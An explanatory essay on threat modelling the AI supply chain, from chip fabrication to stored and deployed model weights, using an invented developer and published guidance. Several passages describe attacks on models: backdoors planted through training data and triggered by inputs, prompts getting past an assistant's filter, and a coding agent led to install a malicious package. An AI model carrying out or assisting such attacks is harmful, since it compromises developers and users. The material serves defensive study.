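# Supply chain threat modelling for AI compute and model weights

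## The chain from chip to deployed model, and what a threat model does

Supply chain threat modelling means working out how an attacker could harm a product through the companies that supply its parts. In artificial intelligence, the product is a trained model. The most valuable targets are the chips that run the model and its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it can do. An attacker who copies the weights can run the model without involving its developer. Altering the chips, or the software between the chips and the weights, may let an attacker copy the weights later or change how the model behaves.

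The developer of a large model makes very little of this itself. It buys accelerators (chips, such as GPUs or TPUs, built for training and running AI models), rents buildings, downloads free software and pays other companies to store and run the model. *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (2022), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, links supply chain risk to buyers' limited view of how suppliers develop and deliver their technology. AI buyers seem to have the same problem. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), surveyed people from 13 organisations, and 78% reported limited or partial visibility of their own AI supply chain. Only 18 people answered, so the 78% is probably 14 people.

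### Ten stages, and who has access at each

This section illustrates the chain with an invented developer, Tarn. Tarn's model has about a trillion weights, which at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Tarn trains the model on 100,000 accelerators in a leased data centre. Most customers use the finished model through a cloud interface, which lets them send and receive text over the internet without access to the weights. One customer has a full copy of the weights on machines at its own site.

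The chain starts with chip design, years before the training run. Engineers at the chip company write the circuit description, using other firms' design software and often licensed, ready-made circuit blocks. They can read the parts of the design they work on, and some of them can change it. None of them can read Tarn's weights, because the weights do not exist yet. The same is true at every stage up to delivery, so an attacker there can only obtain the chip's design or plant something to exploit once the chip is running Tarn's model.

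During fabrication, a second company, the foundry, prints the circuit on silicon. The foundry needs the full layout, so its staff can read it, and someone with access to the layout files could alter them. Engineers call a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuit a hardware Trojan. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, lists corrupting models, planting backdoors and extracting information among the things a Trojan in an accelerator could do. The review cites academic work for this, not a Trojan found in a shipped accelerator.

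Next, a packaging factory, run by the foundry or a contractor, cuts the silicon wafer into individual chips, joins them to their memory and tests the result. Workers there can swap a component or pass off a rejected chip as good. The factory is often also where each chip receives the secret key it will later use to prove its identity, so whoever runs the test equipment may be able to copy keys.

An assembler then mounts the accelerators on boards and the boards in racks. In its annual report of February 2026, the chip designer NVIDIA describes a liquid-cooled system that connects 72 of its GPUs with 36 of its general-purpose processors. At 72 GPUs per system, Tarn needs about 1,400 systems. The assembler can usually also load or replace firmware, the built-in software that starts each device and runs its controllers. Plexal and GCSCC list altered controller software first among hardware weaknesses.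 A firmware compromise can reach the weights, the training data and the model's results.

Shipping adds freight companies, customs officers and warehouse staff to the chain. NVIDIA says its supply chain is mainly concentrated in Asia and is expanding in the United States and Latin America. If Tarn's data centre is in Europe, its racks have crossed at least one border and been handled by several firms. Someone at any of those firms could open a crate and add or replace a part, but the hardware still holds no weights to read.

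Once Tarn's model is hosted in a leased data centre, its weights sit in the memory of machines that the operator's guards, technicians and administrators can physically reach, as can visiting repair engineers from the equipment makers. Smith and Ingram point to an attack, published by researchers in 2021, that recovers entire neural networks from the traffic on the link between a computer's main processor and its GPU. The attacker needs physical access and an unencrypted link, so the obvious remedy is to encrypt the link. A model spread over many accelerators would be harder to collect this way than one that fits on a single card. The operator can also put altered software underneath Tarn's or turn off the power. Chip makers now sell confidential computing, hardware protection that keeps code and data encrypted in memory while in use, as a way to shut the operator out.

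Training software is the stage with the most suppliers and the fewest contracts. Tarn's engineers write their own training code on top of a free framework such as PyTorch, which depends on many smaller packages by people Tarn has never met. All of it runs with Tarn's own permissions, so the author of any package could read or change whatever the training job can, including data, passwords and the weights as they form. In December 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software under the same name as a real PyTorch component. The matching name was enough to make developers' machines install it in place of the real one. According to Smith and Ingram, the attackers collected usernames, environment variables (settings in which programmers often keep passwords) and files from users' home directories. Installing the component only from PyTorch's own index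 would have prevented this.

Tarn saves the weights as files at intervals during training and again when it ends. The weights are most portable at this storage stage. Tarn's researchers can often open the files, and so can the storage provider's administrators unless Tarn encrypts the files and keeps the keys. Anyone who can write to the files can change the weights. Smith and Ingram advise users of pre-trained models to check digital signatures or checksums (short fingerprints that change when the file changes). These checks catch an edit made after signing, but not one made before.

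To answer customers' requests, Tarn loads copies of the weights onto accelerators. Engineers often shrink a model first by storing each number less precisely. Smith and Ingram cite experiments in which this shrinking triggered behaviour that someone had hidden in the model. The cloud company's administrators have much the same access as the data centre's staff had during training, and they may also be able to read what customers ask. Customers see only the answers, but a customer who collects enough of them can use them to train another model, a practice known as distillation, and so copy some of the original model's abilities without the weights.

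The last stage is the copy at the customer's site, where Tarn's control is weakest. There is a similar arrangement at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which announced that its Venado supercomputer, after moving to a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model as a shared resource for the US nuclear security laboratories. OpenAI had said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or another o-series model on Venado for researchers from three laboratories. The customer's administrators run the machine at such a site. Unless the hardware prevents it, Tarn's customer could copy the weights or retrain them to remove safeguards, and Tarn might never know. The customer also worries about whether the copy it received is the model Tarn promised.

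### Writing the threats down

Tarn cannot guard equally against everyone in that account, so it needs a way to decide whom to prioritise. A threat model is a statement of what the defender is protecting, from whom, by what routes an attack could come, and which parties the defender trusts. NIST's glossary defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of something, such as a piece of data or a system.

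An asset is anything that needs protecting. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide for software teams, gives machine learning models as an example, alongside credit card data and military secrets. Tarn has many assets, though most writing on the subject singles out the weights. The attacker is whoever might go after these assets, and a useful description covers what they want, what they can spend and what access they start with. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US Congress's auditors, lists attackers ranging from foreign intelligence services and corporate spies to disgruntled employees and sellers of counterfeit goods. A disgruntled technician may already have a badge to the data centre, while an intelligence service may have to find a way in but can take years to do it.

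A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parties that do not fully trust each other. A post on the security blog Shostack + Friends describes it as the place where the parties interact. Software diagrams usually show it as a dotted line. Microsoft's *Trust boundary* includes firewalls and connections to third-party services among its examples. Tarn's boundaries include some that a software diagram would probably miss, such as the loading dock where the racks arrive.

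Microsoft recommends that each written threat cover the attacker, the preconditions, the action and the consequences. One entry for Tarn might describe a data centre technician with access to a running server whose internal links are unencrypted, who records the traffic and leaves with part of the weights. Microsoft also advises teams to challenge their assumptions, such as "We assume that cloud computing services are inherently trustworthy." If Tarn makes that assumption, its threat model will leave out the technician, even though he could still record the traffic.

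The three standard kinds of consequence are losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* defines a loss of confidentiality as the unauthorised disclosure of information, and integrity as protection against improper modification or destruction. Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* page quotes the same standard's definition of availability as "timely and reliable access to and use of information". These definitions were written for information, but they also apply to chips without much difficulty.

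| What fails | Weights | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | A storage administrator copies the 2 terabytes | A foundry employee passes the circuit layout to a competitor |
| Integrity | An intruder edits the numbers so that a certain phrase makes the model give false answers | An assembler installs firmware with a hidden way in |
| Availability | An extortionist encrypts every stored copy | Malware stops a foundry, and Tarn receives 60,000 accelerators when it ordered 100,000 |

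The last of these has some precedent. Plexal and GCSCC cite malware that reached TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes many of the leading AI chips, through an outside IT supplier in 2018.

### When the supplier is the way in

A supply chain attack reaches its victim through a supplier's product, service or access. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2021) describes a software supply chain attack as one in which an attacker breaks into a vendor's network and adds malicious code to the product before the vendor sends it out. The fake PyTorch component would not count under that wording, since nobody had to break into PyTorch. It would count under NIST's glossary entry for *supply chain attack*, which covers any exploitation of weaknesses in the target's supply network, at any point in a system's life, including parts of the network inside the target's own organisation. NIST's broader definition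 is more useful for a developer like Tarn, because few of the people in the ten stages would need to break into anything to carry out an attack.

The best-known case did not involve AI. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. According to GAO, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service was inside SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, tried out test code, and from February 2020 planted a backdoor in a file that SolarWinds then shipped in its updates. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) shows why the customers' defences did not help. The file carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature and came from its website, and authorised administrators installed it, so checking the update's source would not have revealed the backdoor. The backdoor then lay idle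 for up to two weeks and disguised its traffic as Orion's. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the update and that the intruders went on to compromise fewer than 100; a White House official put the number of compromised federal agencies at nine. SolarWinds was best placed to stop the attack, for instance by comparing the finished update with the code its programmers had written. Customers could have limited the damage by barring Orion from contacting unfamiliar internet addresses, but they had no good way to detect that the update was bad.

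### A chain is not a stack

People use "supply chain" to mean two different things about Tarn's position. One is a chain, a sequence of suppliers over time, from the chip designer to the foundry, the packager and so on to the customer's site. The other is a stack of levels that all work at once to answer a customer's question: the chips, their firmware, the operating system, the serving software and the weights. Each level depends on the ones beneath it.

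A stack of components is easy to confuse with a chain of stages. Plexal and GCSCC divide the AI supply chain into five levels: hardware, compute infrastructure, an "AI core" (data, algorithm and model), deployment, and user interfaces. These are mostly layers of a stack, but the hardware level groups servers and firmware with circuit design, fabrication and assembly, which were finished before Tarn took delivery. Smith and Ingram list components (models, data, software, run-time environments, hardware) separately from the stages of the system's life, which run from collecting data to maintenance.

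Tarn uses the chain to find out who had the part, when, and whether anyone checked it at the handover, and the stack to find out who controls a level now and what that level can do to the ones above. A single attack can raise both sets of questions. A hardware Trojan, for example, enters the chain at fabrication and does its damage in the stack, perhaps years later and at another site.

A supplier can also appear at several levels of the stack. NVIDIA sells the GPU, the CPU beside it and the rack-scale system that joins them, along with software that it calls "essentially an operating system for enterprise AI applications." A diagram of Tarn's stack would show these as separate boxes, each with its own threats and controls, but an intruder with enough access inside NVIDIA might be able to reach all of them.

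## Dividing the system into layers and components

A layered threat model divides the system into levels, such as hardware, infrastructure and model, and lists the threats to each level and the controls that would prevent them. Some schemes use unordered components instead of layers, but people work through them in much the same way, one part at a time. Most published guidance on AI supply chains starts from a diagram of such parts, even though suppliers such as NVIDIA span several of them.

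### The case for layers

Layers help a team cover the whole system. If Tarn's security staff planned from recent news, they would probably think hard about malicious Python packages and forget about firmware. A list of layers has a heading for hardware, so they would have to fill it in or acknowledge the gap.

Dividing the system into layers also makes it easier to give each control an owner, because layers roughly match how companies divide the work. Facilities staff look after the machines, platform engineers run the storage, and researchers handle the weights. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from an open project of the standards body OASIS, describes how ownership changes with the hosting arrangement. An organisation that runs a model in its own building is responsible for everything, including checks on the hardware it buys.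 If it rents cloud machines, the provider takes over the servers, storage and physical network, but the customer must still secure the operating system and the settings. Under a fully managed service, the customer has limited control, mainly over network settings and who can log in.

Dividing the system into layers and components also gives organisations a shared vocabulary. A bank that reports "an AI supply chain problem" might mean late GPUs or a poisoned dataset, and its supplier needs to know which. Plexal and Oxford's GCSCC wrote their five-level taxonomy largely to give different industries common terms. In the same small survey that asked about visibility, they found that 28% of participating organisations had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems. Those organisations presumably had to explain to their new vendors what they wanted done differently.

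Organisations already buy by component, with one contract for racks and another for cloud storage, so a layered model suits purchasing well. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and its allies have built their guidance around such a model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the first version and expanded it in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries, including the NSA. The joint text, which New Zealand's NCSC-NZ publishes as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, includes a "key question" for most risks, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" A buyer can put that question to a vendor almost word for word. The agencies also suggest contract terms on audit rights, continuity of service and the vendor's use of customer data for training, which an auditor can check later.

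The main alternative is to sort threats by type. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) sorts supply chain threats into 22 types in four groups, such as "Model Manipulation and Tampering". Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects that a designer cannot tell from a threat's type where to put a defence. For example, "adversarial inputs" can include both inputs with tiny, calculated changes that cause a model to make errors and planted documents that corrupt a system's stored memory, but defending against the first requires work on the model, while the second requires work on the memory store. The objection is a good one, though it applies less to Cisco's scheme than to a bare list of attacks, since Cisco lists relevant file types and a mitigation for each threat.

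### Four schemes compared

The allied agencies name six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. They cover infrastructure and hardware together in one very short chapter. They write that most hardware risks mirror those of conventional systems, though accelerators' drivers and firmware give attackers some additional openings. They advise organisations to insist on signed drivers and firmware, turn on verified boot (a check at start-up that nobody has altered the software), keep logs and run management traffic on a separate network. This advice is sensible but covers only machines that an organisation has already received. Elsewhere the agencies tell organisations to identify their manufacturers and subcontractors, which would include a foundry, but they do not suggest what to ask a foundry.

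The allied guidance's chapter on models lists four risks: malicious code in a saved model file, malicious changes to the model, malware hidden among the weights, and inputs designed to fool the model. It does not list theft of the weights. That makes sense for an organisation that downloads other people's models, but Tarn would have to add theft, which is probably the risk it cares about most.

The Coalition for Secure AI divides the system into four parts (data, model, application and infrastructure) and covers them twice, once for organisations that make a model and once for those that use someone else's. Most parts come with a table of threats, mitigations and impacts. These tables describe how someone might tamper with weights more specifically than the allied guidance does. In one example, an insider alters a recently saved copy of a model in training and then forces training to resume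 from it. The listed mitigations are tight access controls and a digital signature on every saved copy. The infrastructure part mostly covers cloud platforms, software containers and development tools. It has some advice for organisations that run their own machines, including start-up checks for tampering during transit or installation. It deliberately leaves out how factories make the chips, because the document comes from the coalition's group on software supply chains.

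Plexal and GCSCC go further down, to chip design and fabrication, but the hardware weaknesses they list are mostly in firmware, unverified chips and side channels (leaks through timing or power use, for example). Their three case studies concern data, models and connections to outside services. They include the foundry in the threat model but say little about which threats to list for it.

*Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), a report for the think tank New America, divides data centres into six layers: hardware and compute, network and storage, model and data, software and application, physical access, and geopolitical. Lee recommends technical measures, company policies and national rules for each layer. At the software layer, for instance, engineers would try to break into the software, the company would allow only tested software in its data centres, and the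 government would give contracts only to operators that follow certain security practices.

Lee also notes that factories in Taiwan make most AI-specific GPUs, and that a worldwide network of suppliers can deliver counterfeit or flawed parts even if no attacker interferes. Lee warns that Chinese companies make many data centre components, including most transformer substations, and could install backdoors in them. The report draws on more than 100 sources and five expert interviews, and leaves most technical detail to earlier work by the research organisation RAND and others.

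| Scheme | Parts | Intended readers | How far down it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied guidance | Training data; models; software; infrastructure; hardware; third-party services | Organisations that deploy or develop AI | Drivers and firmware on delivered machines |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Data; model; application; infrastructure | Executives, security staff and AI engineers | Software and hosting, with start-up checks for an organisation's own machines |
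| Plexal and GCSCC | Hardware; compute infrastructure; AI core; deployment; integration and user interfaces | Organisations adopting AI, in any sector | Chip design and fabrication |
| Lee | Hardware and compute; network and storage; model and data; software and application; physical access; geopolitical | Data centre operators and policymakers | Chip factories and equipment makers, partly as a geopolitical risk |

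If Tarn relied only on the allied guidance or the coalition's document, its threat model would probably leave out the foundry and the packaging factory. Leaving them out is reasonable for most organisations, because a company that rents a few GPUs cannot make demands of a chip factory, but Tarn is buying 100,000 accelerators and can at least ask questions.

### When are two layers really different?

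These schemes differ in where they divide the system. One covers hardware and infrastructure in the same chapter, while another treats them as separate levels. Looking at computer networks, which engineers have divided into layers for decades, helps in deciding whether a division is in the right place.

OSI, the standard reference model for networks, has seven layers. The lowest one turns data into electrical, radio or light signals. Layers above it find a route between networks and put pieces of data back in order, and the top layer serves programs such as web browsers. Each layer uses the one below without depending on how that layer works, so a browser behaves the same way over a cable as over Wi-Fi. The division also helps to place defences, because a lock on the wiring cupboard stops someone from tapping the cable but doesn't protect against a fraudulent website.

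Chu credits the OSI model with making each layer's trust boundaries, data formats and security responsibilities explicit, and proposes something similar for AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan, remember and operate tools. Chu's criterion is that two sets of openings for attack belong to distinct layers if and only if they meet both of these conditions:

- They have independent trust boundaries, so that a defender watching one cannot detect an attack on the other without additional monitoring.
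- Their controls do not transfer, so that what works at one cannot be applied at the other.

A signature check on one of Tarn's weights files will catch an edit to that file but not a change to the firmware in Tarn's accelerators, and a firmware check will not catch an edited weights file. By Chu's criterion, the weights files and the firmware therefore belong to different layers, and Tarn needs both checks.

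Other headings seem to fail the test. A rented storage server has much the same openings as one Tarn owns, and encryption works on both, so "third-party services" looks more like a type of supplier than a layer. Lee's geopolitical layer mainly describes who is attacking. In Lee's example, training data needs protection from hackers at the model and data layer, intruders at the physical layer and state-sponsored attackers at the geopolitical layer, but the state's hackers would still have to get the data out of the same storage. These headings can be useful reminders, but a team that treats them as layers will list some threats twice.

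Chu also offers a short proof that controls do not transfer. Suppose a control examines only one layer, and an attack makes changes only in another. The control then receives exactly the same inputs as it would without the attack, so its chance of raising an alarm is the same:

Pr(alarm | attack in another layer) = Pr(alarm | no attack)

If Tarn's signature check gives one false alarm per thousand files, it will still give one alarm per thousand files when the firmware is compromised. The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Chu argues that most deployed defences do read a single layer, but describes several real attacks that cross layers.

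Chu wrote the criterion for agents and explicitly excluded the physical security of hardware. The seven layers in Chu's model cover things like memory, tools and coordination between agents, so applying the criterion to firmware extends it beyond its original scope. The layers are also not always separate objects. The same weights appear in two of them, once as trained numbers that an attacker could alter and once as the reasoning they produce while the agent runs. Chu describes the layers as a way to decide where controls should go and does not claim that they are physically separate.

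The comparison with networks also has a weakness. A browser can encrypt a message before passing it to the lower layers, so its user does not have to trust the cable. AI systems are less able to do this because, as the Coalition for Secure AI points out, models generally need unencrypted data to work. The chip must therefore hold the data in readable form, and whoever controls the chip is much better placed to read it than someone with access to a network cable.

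*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses a looser rule, separating stages that differ in the trust involved, the target or the method of attack. It separates software updates from the first delivery because updates spread automatically. The SolarWinds attack, which spread through a software update, would belong in the updates stage. It also separates running the servers from answering requests, because overloading a server or changing its settings is a different attack from sending the model a malicious instruction. The rule produces many stages (one is numbered 4.11), and a small team may not have time to analyse them all.

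### One pass through Tarn's system

Once a team has chosen its layers, it needs a way to find threats in each. Many teams use STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in the 1990s. Its name comes from six types of threat:

- Spoofing: pretending to be another person, device or program.
- Tampering: changing data, software or hardware without permission.
- Repudiation: doing something and then being able to deny it, usually because there is no reliable record.
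- Information disclosure: revealing information to someone who should not have it.
- Denial of service: making a system unavailable to the people who need it.
- Elevation of privilege: gaining permissions that the attacker should not have.

Tarn's team takes three layers and asks, for each threat type, how it could happen there. That makes 18 boxes to fill.

| Threat type | Hardware | Infrastructure | Model |
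|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A counterfeit accelerator uses a key copied at the packaging factory and passes as genuine | An intruder logs in to Tarn's cloud account with an engineer's stolen password | Someone sends the on-site customer a different model under Tarn's name |
| Tampering | A worker at the assembler loads altered firmware | A cloud administrator changes the software that serves the model | An insider edits a saved copy of the weights and forces training to restart from it |
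| Repudiation | Someone swaps a part in transit, and no carrier's records show who opened the crate | An administrator reads Tarn's files and deletes the log entry | A researcher exports the weights from a shared account, so Tarn cannot tell who did it |
| Information disclosure | Traces of the weights remain in a GPU's memory, and another program reads them | A shared cache of answers gives one customer another customer's text | A departing employee takes a copy of the weights to a competitor |
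| Denial of service | Planted firmware shuts down thousands of accelerators at once | A flood of requests keeps paying customers out | An intruder deletes the saved weights, and Tarn loses weeks of training |
| Elevation of privilege | A technician uses a flaw in a server's management chip to take over the operating system | Another cloud customer breaks out of its own virtual machine and controls the computer underneath | A downloaded model file runs hidden code with the permissions of the engineer who opens it |

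The literature supports several of these entries. The Coalition for Secure AI describes the edited training copy and warns about leaks between customers through shared caches. Lee reports that GPUs do not always isolate memory properly, so data can carry over from one process to another and expose weights.

The next step is to give every entry a control and an owner. One entry is the downloaded model file that runs hidden code, which is possible because some file formats, including Python's pickle, can execute code when a program opens them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) reports that in February 2024 researchers found about a hundred models on Hugging Face that could run malicious code on any machine that loaded them. The attacker only had to upload a file and wait for somebody to open it to gain control of whatever that person's account could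 reach. A format that stores only weights would have prevented this, and the allied agencies say that such formats rarely have significant downsides. Tarn can therefore make its platform engineers responsible for banning the unsafe formats, and an auditor can search the company's storage for any remaining files in those formats.

The hardware column is harder to finish because the people who could prevent most of those threats work for the packaging factory, the assembler or a freight company. Tarn can write terms into its contracts and inspect machines when they arrive, but it cannot assign its own staff to watch the assembler's firmware server. Clear ownership is one of the main attractions of layers, and it is much easier to achieve for the model than for the chip it runs on.

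STRIDE does not account for how likely each threat is or who could carry it out. The departing employee and a foreign intelligence service would both fit in the same category, although defending against them costs very different amounts. To separate them, Tarn would have to start from the attacker, as RAND does with its attack vectors. It is also unclear which of the six threats covers distillation, because a customer who trains a rival model on Tarn's answers has received only text that Tarn agreed to sell. Most teams would probably classify distillation as information disclosure.

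### Gaps that users of these schemes admit

The software layer in a layered model can contain thousands of suppliers. The Coalition for Secure AI says machine learning practitioners "cannot reasonably track" the versions of all their transitive dependencies (the packages that their packages rely on). It recommends automated tools, starting with a software bill of materials, which lists everything that went into a program.

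To measure how long such a list might be, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems. The projects named 4,664 dependencies directly, and tracing the dependencies of those dependencies, and so on, led to 11,508 packages. The whole set contained about 392 million lines of code. One of Tarn's engineers, reviewing 1,000 lines an hour, would need nearly 200 working years to read it all.

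An attack early in 2026 came through one of these indirect suppliers. LiteLLM is a software library that lets programs use many AI models in the same way. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, attackers exploited a compromised dependency in the system that builds and publishes LiteLLM, and released a version with a backdoor that stole cloud credentials and other keys from the people who installed it. Tarn could have had LiteLLM in its software box, checked that the release came from the right project, and still installed the backdoor. If Tarn had kept each package at a version it had already checked, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends, it would have been protected until it chose to upgrade.

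Other components cannot be checked by inspection. Cesarano and Monperrus separate artefacts such as training scripts, whose behaviour people can work out by reading them, from trained weights, whose behaviour nobody can infer by looking at the numbers. A customer can sometimes verify ordinary software by rebuilding it from source code and checking that the result matches, but repeating the training run for a model like Tarn's would not give exactly the same weights. A checksum therefore cannot show Tarn's customer that the file came from the training run Tarn described. Testing helps, though the allied agencies acknowledge that a backdoored model can perform normally until it receives its hidden trigger.

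The agencies want organisations to ask for an AI bill of materials, which would cover a model's data and training as well as its software. This would be an improvement, but the supplier writes the list. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* warns that someone could forge the records, and that a very detailed list could reveal proprietary information that helps an attacker choose a target. Tarn therefore has reason to ask its suppliers for more detail than it would want to give its own customers.

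Some problems do not belong to a single layer or component. Plexal and GCSCC identify 11 "grey zones" in which control or responsibility is unclear. One is the automated tooling that builds and releases software, which may draw on several vendors and install updates without anyone reviewing them. Another is the use of AI tools that the security team does not know about. The allied agencies likewise warn that working with outside providers can leave both sides unsure who is responsible for what. For example, Tarn might assume that its data centre operator checks replacement parts when an accelerator fails, while the operator assumes that the repair company does. Nobody would then check the parts, even though each layer had an assigned owner.

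## Starting from the asset

At the end of the last example, Tarn and its data centre operator each had an owner for every layer, but still nobody checked the replacement parts. Another way to build a threat model is to pick something worth stealing or corrupting and follow it wherever it goes. If Tarn followed its weights, it might find that its servers keep a copy on a local drive to load the model quickly. A server sent away for repair could take that copy with it, so the repair company belongs in the threat model whichever layer it falls under.

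### How the asset-centric method works

Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) of Intel set out a full version of this approach for AI in *Threat Modeling for AI*. They object to "top-down" methods, in which a team takes a known attack and asks, "How can this attack be performed on my design?" Their main example is ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A team using ATLAS maps each step of an attack onto its own product, then has to go through the product again for the next attack.

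They think this suits AI badly because different firms often collect the data, train the model, test it and run it, each on its own equipment. A small flaw at one firm can become serious when combined with a flaw at another. A developer that buys a dataset or a pre-trained model usually can't see how the supplier made it, so it can't map an attack onto the supplier's systems.

Their alternative starts with eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, details that accompany outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters (including weights), the criteria for checking a model, the results of those checks, and hyperparameters (settings such as the model's architecture). An attacker can have any of nine capabilities over each:

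- Four kinds of reading: seeing all of the asset, seeing part of it, inferring something about it indirectly, or just observing when and how often the system uses it.
- Four kinds of writing: changing anything, making limited changes, influencing the asset through something it depends on, or contributing new material without seeing the rest.
- Withholding the asset from the people who need it.

The team then works through five steps:

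1. For each stage of the system's life, it lists the assets and works out what capabilities the known vulnerabilities would give an attacker.
2. For anything that comes from outside, it writes down what an attacker might have done before delivery, and gives reasons for ruling anything out.
3. It breaks known attacks down into the minimum capabilities that each one requires. Other teams can reuse this list for other products.
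4. It compares the attacker's capabilities with the requirements of each attack.
5. It chooses defences against the attacks that turn out to be feasible.

In the fourth step, an attack counts as feasible if the attacker has the necessary capability, or a stronger one, for every asset the attack requires.

To use a backdoor, for example, an attacker must first plant a hidden trigger in the model by contributing to its training data, then activate the trigger by making limited changes to the model's inputs. Tarn trains partly on public web pages, and any customer can choose what to type, so Tarn has to treat a backdoor as feasible even for someone with no access to its machines.

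I think in practice the method's main attraction is that it divides the work sensibly.

A hardware engineer who knows little about attacks on AI can report that a certain fault would let someone briefly alter the weights while the model is running. The rest of the team can then use the list of attacks to look up what an attacker could do with this ability.

The evidence for the method is two worked examples. In one, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues analyse an assistant that looks up company documents before answering, and conclude that clever prompts might get past its filter. In the other, an attacker gets a coding agent to install a malicious package with the same name as an internal one, much like the fake PyTorch component. Both findings are plausible, but a competent team would probably have reached them without the method. The paper doesn't compare the method with ATLAS, so it doesn't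 show whether asset-centric teams find more threats or work faster.

The method's third step also still needs a catalogue of known attacks. The published matching rule pools capabilities without checking that a single attacker has all of them, although the paper advises recording which attacker could gain what. Its advice on outside suppliers is weaker, because it allows a team to trust a component more if the producer has a good reputation. SolarWinds' customers could have used the same reasoning to trust Orion, which attackers had compromised. The paper recommends combining the two approaches.

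### The argument for weights

Eight types of asset are too many to protect equally. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrates on the weights, partly because they combine almost everything a developer puts into training: the compute, the data and the improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone recreating those weights would need all the same inputs.

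A thief needs much less. RAND lists only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. It put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a model processes), so generating a 100,000-word novel would cost less than 70 cents. These are 2024 estimates, but the gap between the two costs is so large that the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures.

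The other part of the argument is that weights are easier to protect than architectures or training data. An engineer can carry an architecture out in their head, and many staff need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources. Weights take up terabytes, and most people who use them never need to read the whole file, so a developer can give staff an interface that runs the model without letting them export the weights.

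Size helps because copying takes time:

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ speed of the connection

If the machines holding Tarn's 2 terabytes could send out only 1 megabyte per second, transferring a full copy would take about 23 days. Some experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying a copy out on a drive.

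Large transfers may not stand out inside Tarn either. If Tarn saves its weights every six hours during a 100-day training run, it writes 400 copies, or 800 terabytes. One more transfer of 2 terabytes would be easy to miss unless Tarn records which copies it meant to make.

### Every copy of Tarn's weights

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including from additional, less secure copies. It advises developers to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, which Tarn can't do until it knows where the copies are.

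In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an Atlantic Council report, Sherman (2025) suggests asking whether data is at rest, in motion or in processing. The distinction is useful here because ordinary encryption protects data in the first two states but not the third. The table below assumes that Tarn encrypts its weights in storage and in transit, keeps the keys in a rented key-management service, and does not use confidential computing.

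| Copy | Unencrypted? | Suppliers who could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights taking shape during training | Yes, in accelerator memory | Data centre operator; firmware makers; authors of packages in the training code |
| Checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Only while a job saves or loads them | Storage company (encrypted files only); package authors |
| Researchers' copies | Yes, while an experiment runs | Company that rents out the machines; authors of research tools |
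| Backup at a second site | No | Backup company (encrypted files only) |
| Copies moving between sites | No | Network carriers (encrypted traffic only) |
| Copies answering customers' requests | Yes, in accelerator memory | Cloud company; firmware makers; authors of serving software |
| Copies on servers' local drives | Yes, if Tarn forgot to encrypt those drives | Repair company; data centre technicians |
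| Copy at the customer's site | Yes, once the model is running | The customer's administrators and maintenance firms |

A layered model might have a single box for all of these. The table shows that the backup company, though it stores a complete file, is a smaller worry than the firm whose firmware runs beneath the serving copies. It also shows where confidential computing would help, since most of the unencrypted copies are in use. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, though RAND judged the technology not ready for production in mid-2024.

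The encrypted rows are only as safe as their keys. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues treat a key as a separate asset, because a thief who steals encrypted data needs the key as well. Tarn should therefore add its key-management provider to the map, and any of its staff who have emergency access. Experts told RAND that people in legal or operations departments sometimes have access to every relevant key, even at organisations with several layers of defence.

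Some suppliers can give attackers a route to the asset even though their own work doesn't involve it. RAND cites the breach of the US retailer Target, in which attackers compromised a heating and ventilation contractor, then used its access to Target's network to reach systems that stored consumer data. Keeping the contractor's account on a separate network would have closed that route. Tarn's data centre also has cooling contractors, and a map that lists only the companies storing or running the weights would leave them out.

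### Assets that are harder to map

Tarn's training methods may be worth as much as its weights, and they are much harder to trace. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight might exist in code, in a slide deck and in several people's heads at once. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to leak in a conversation at a party, so they lack the protection that weights get from their size.

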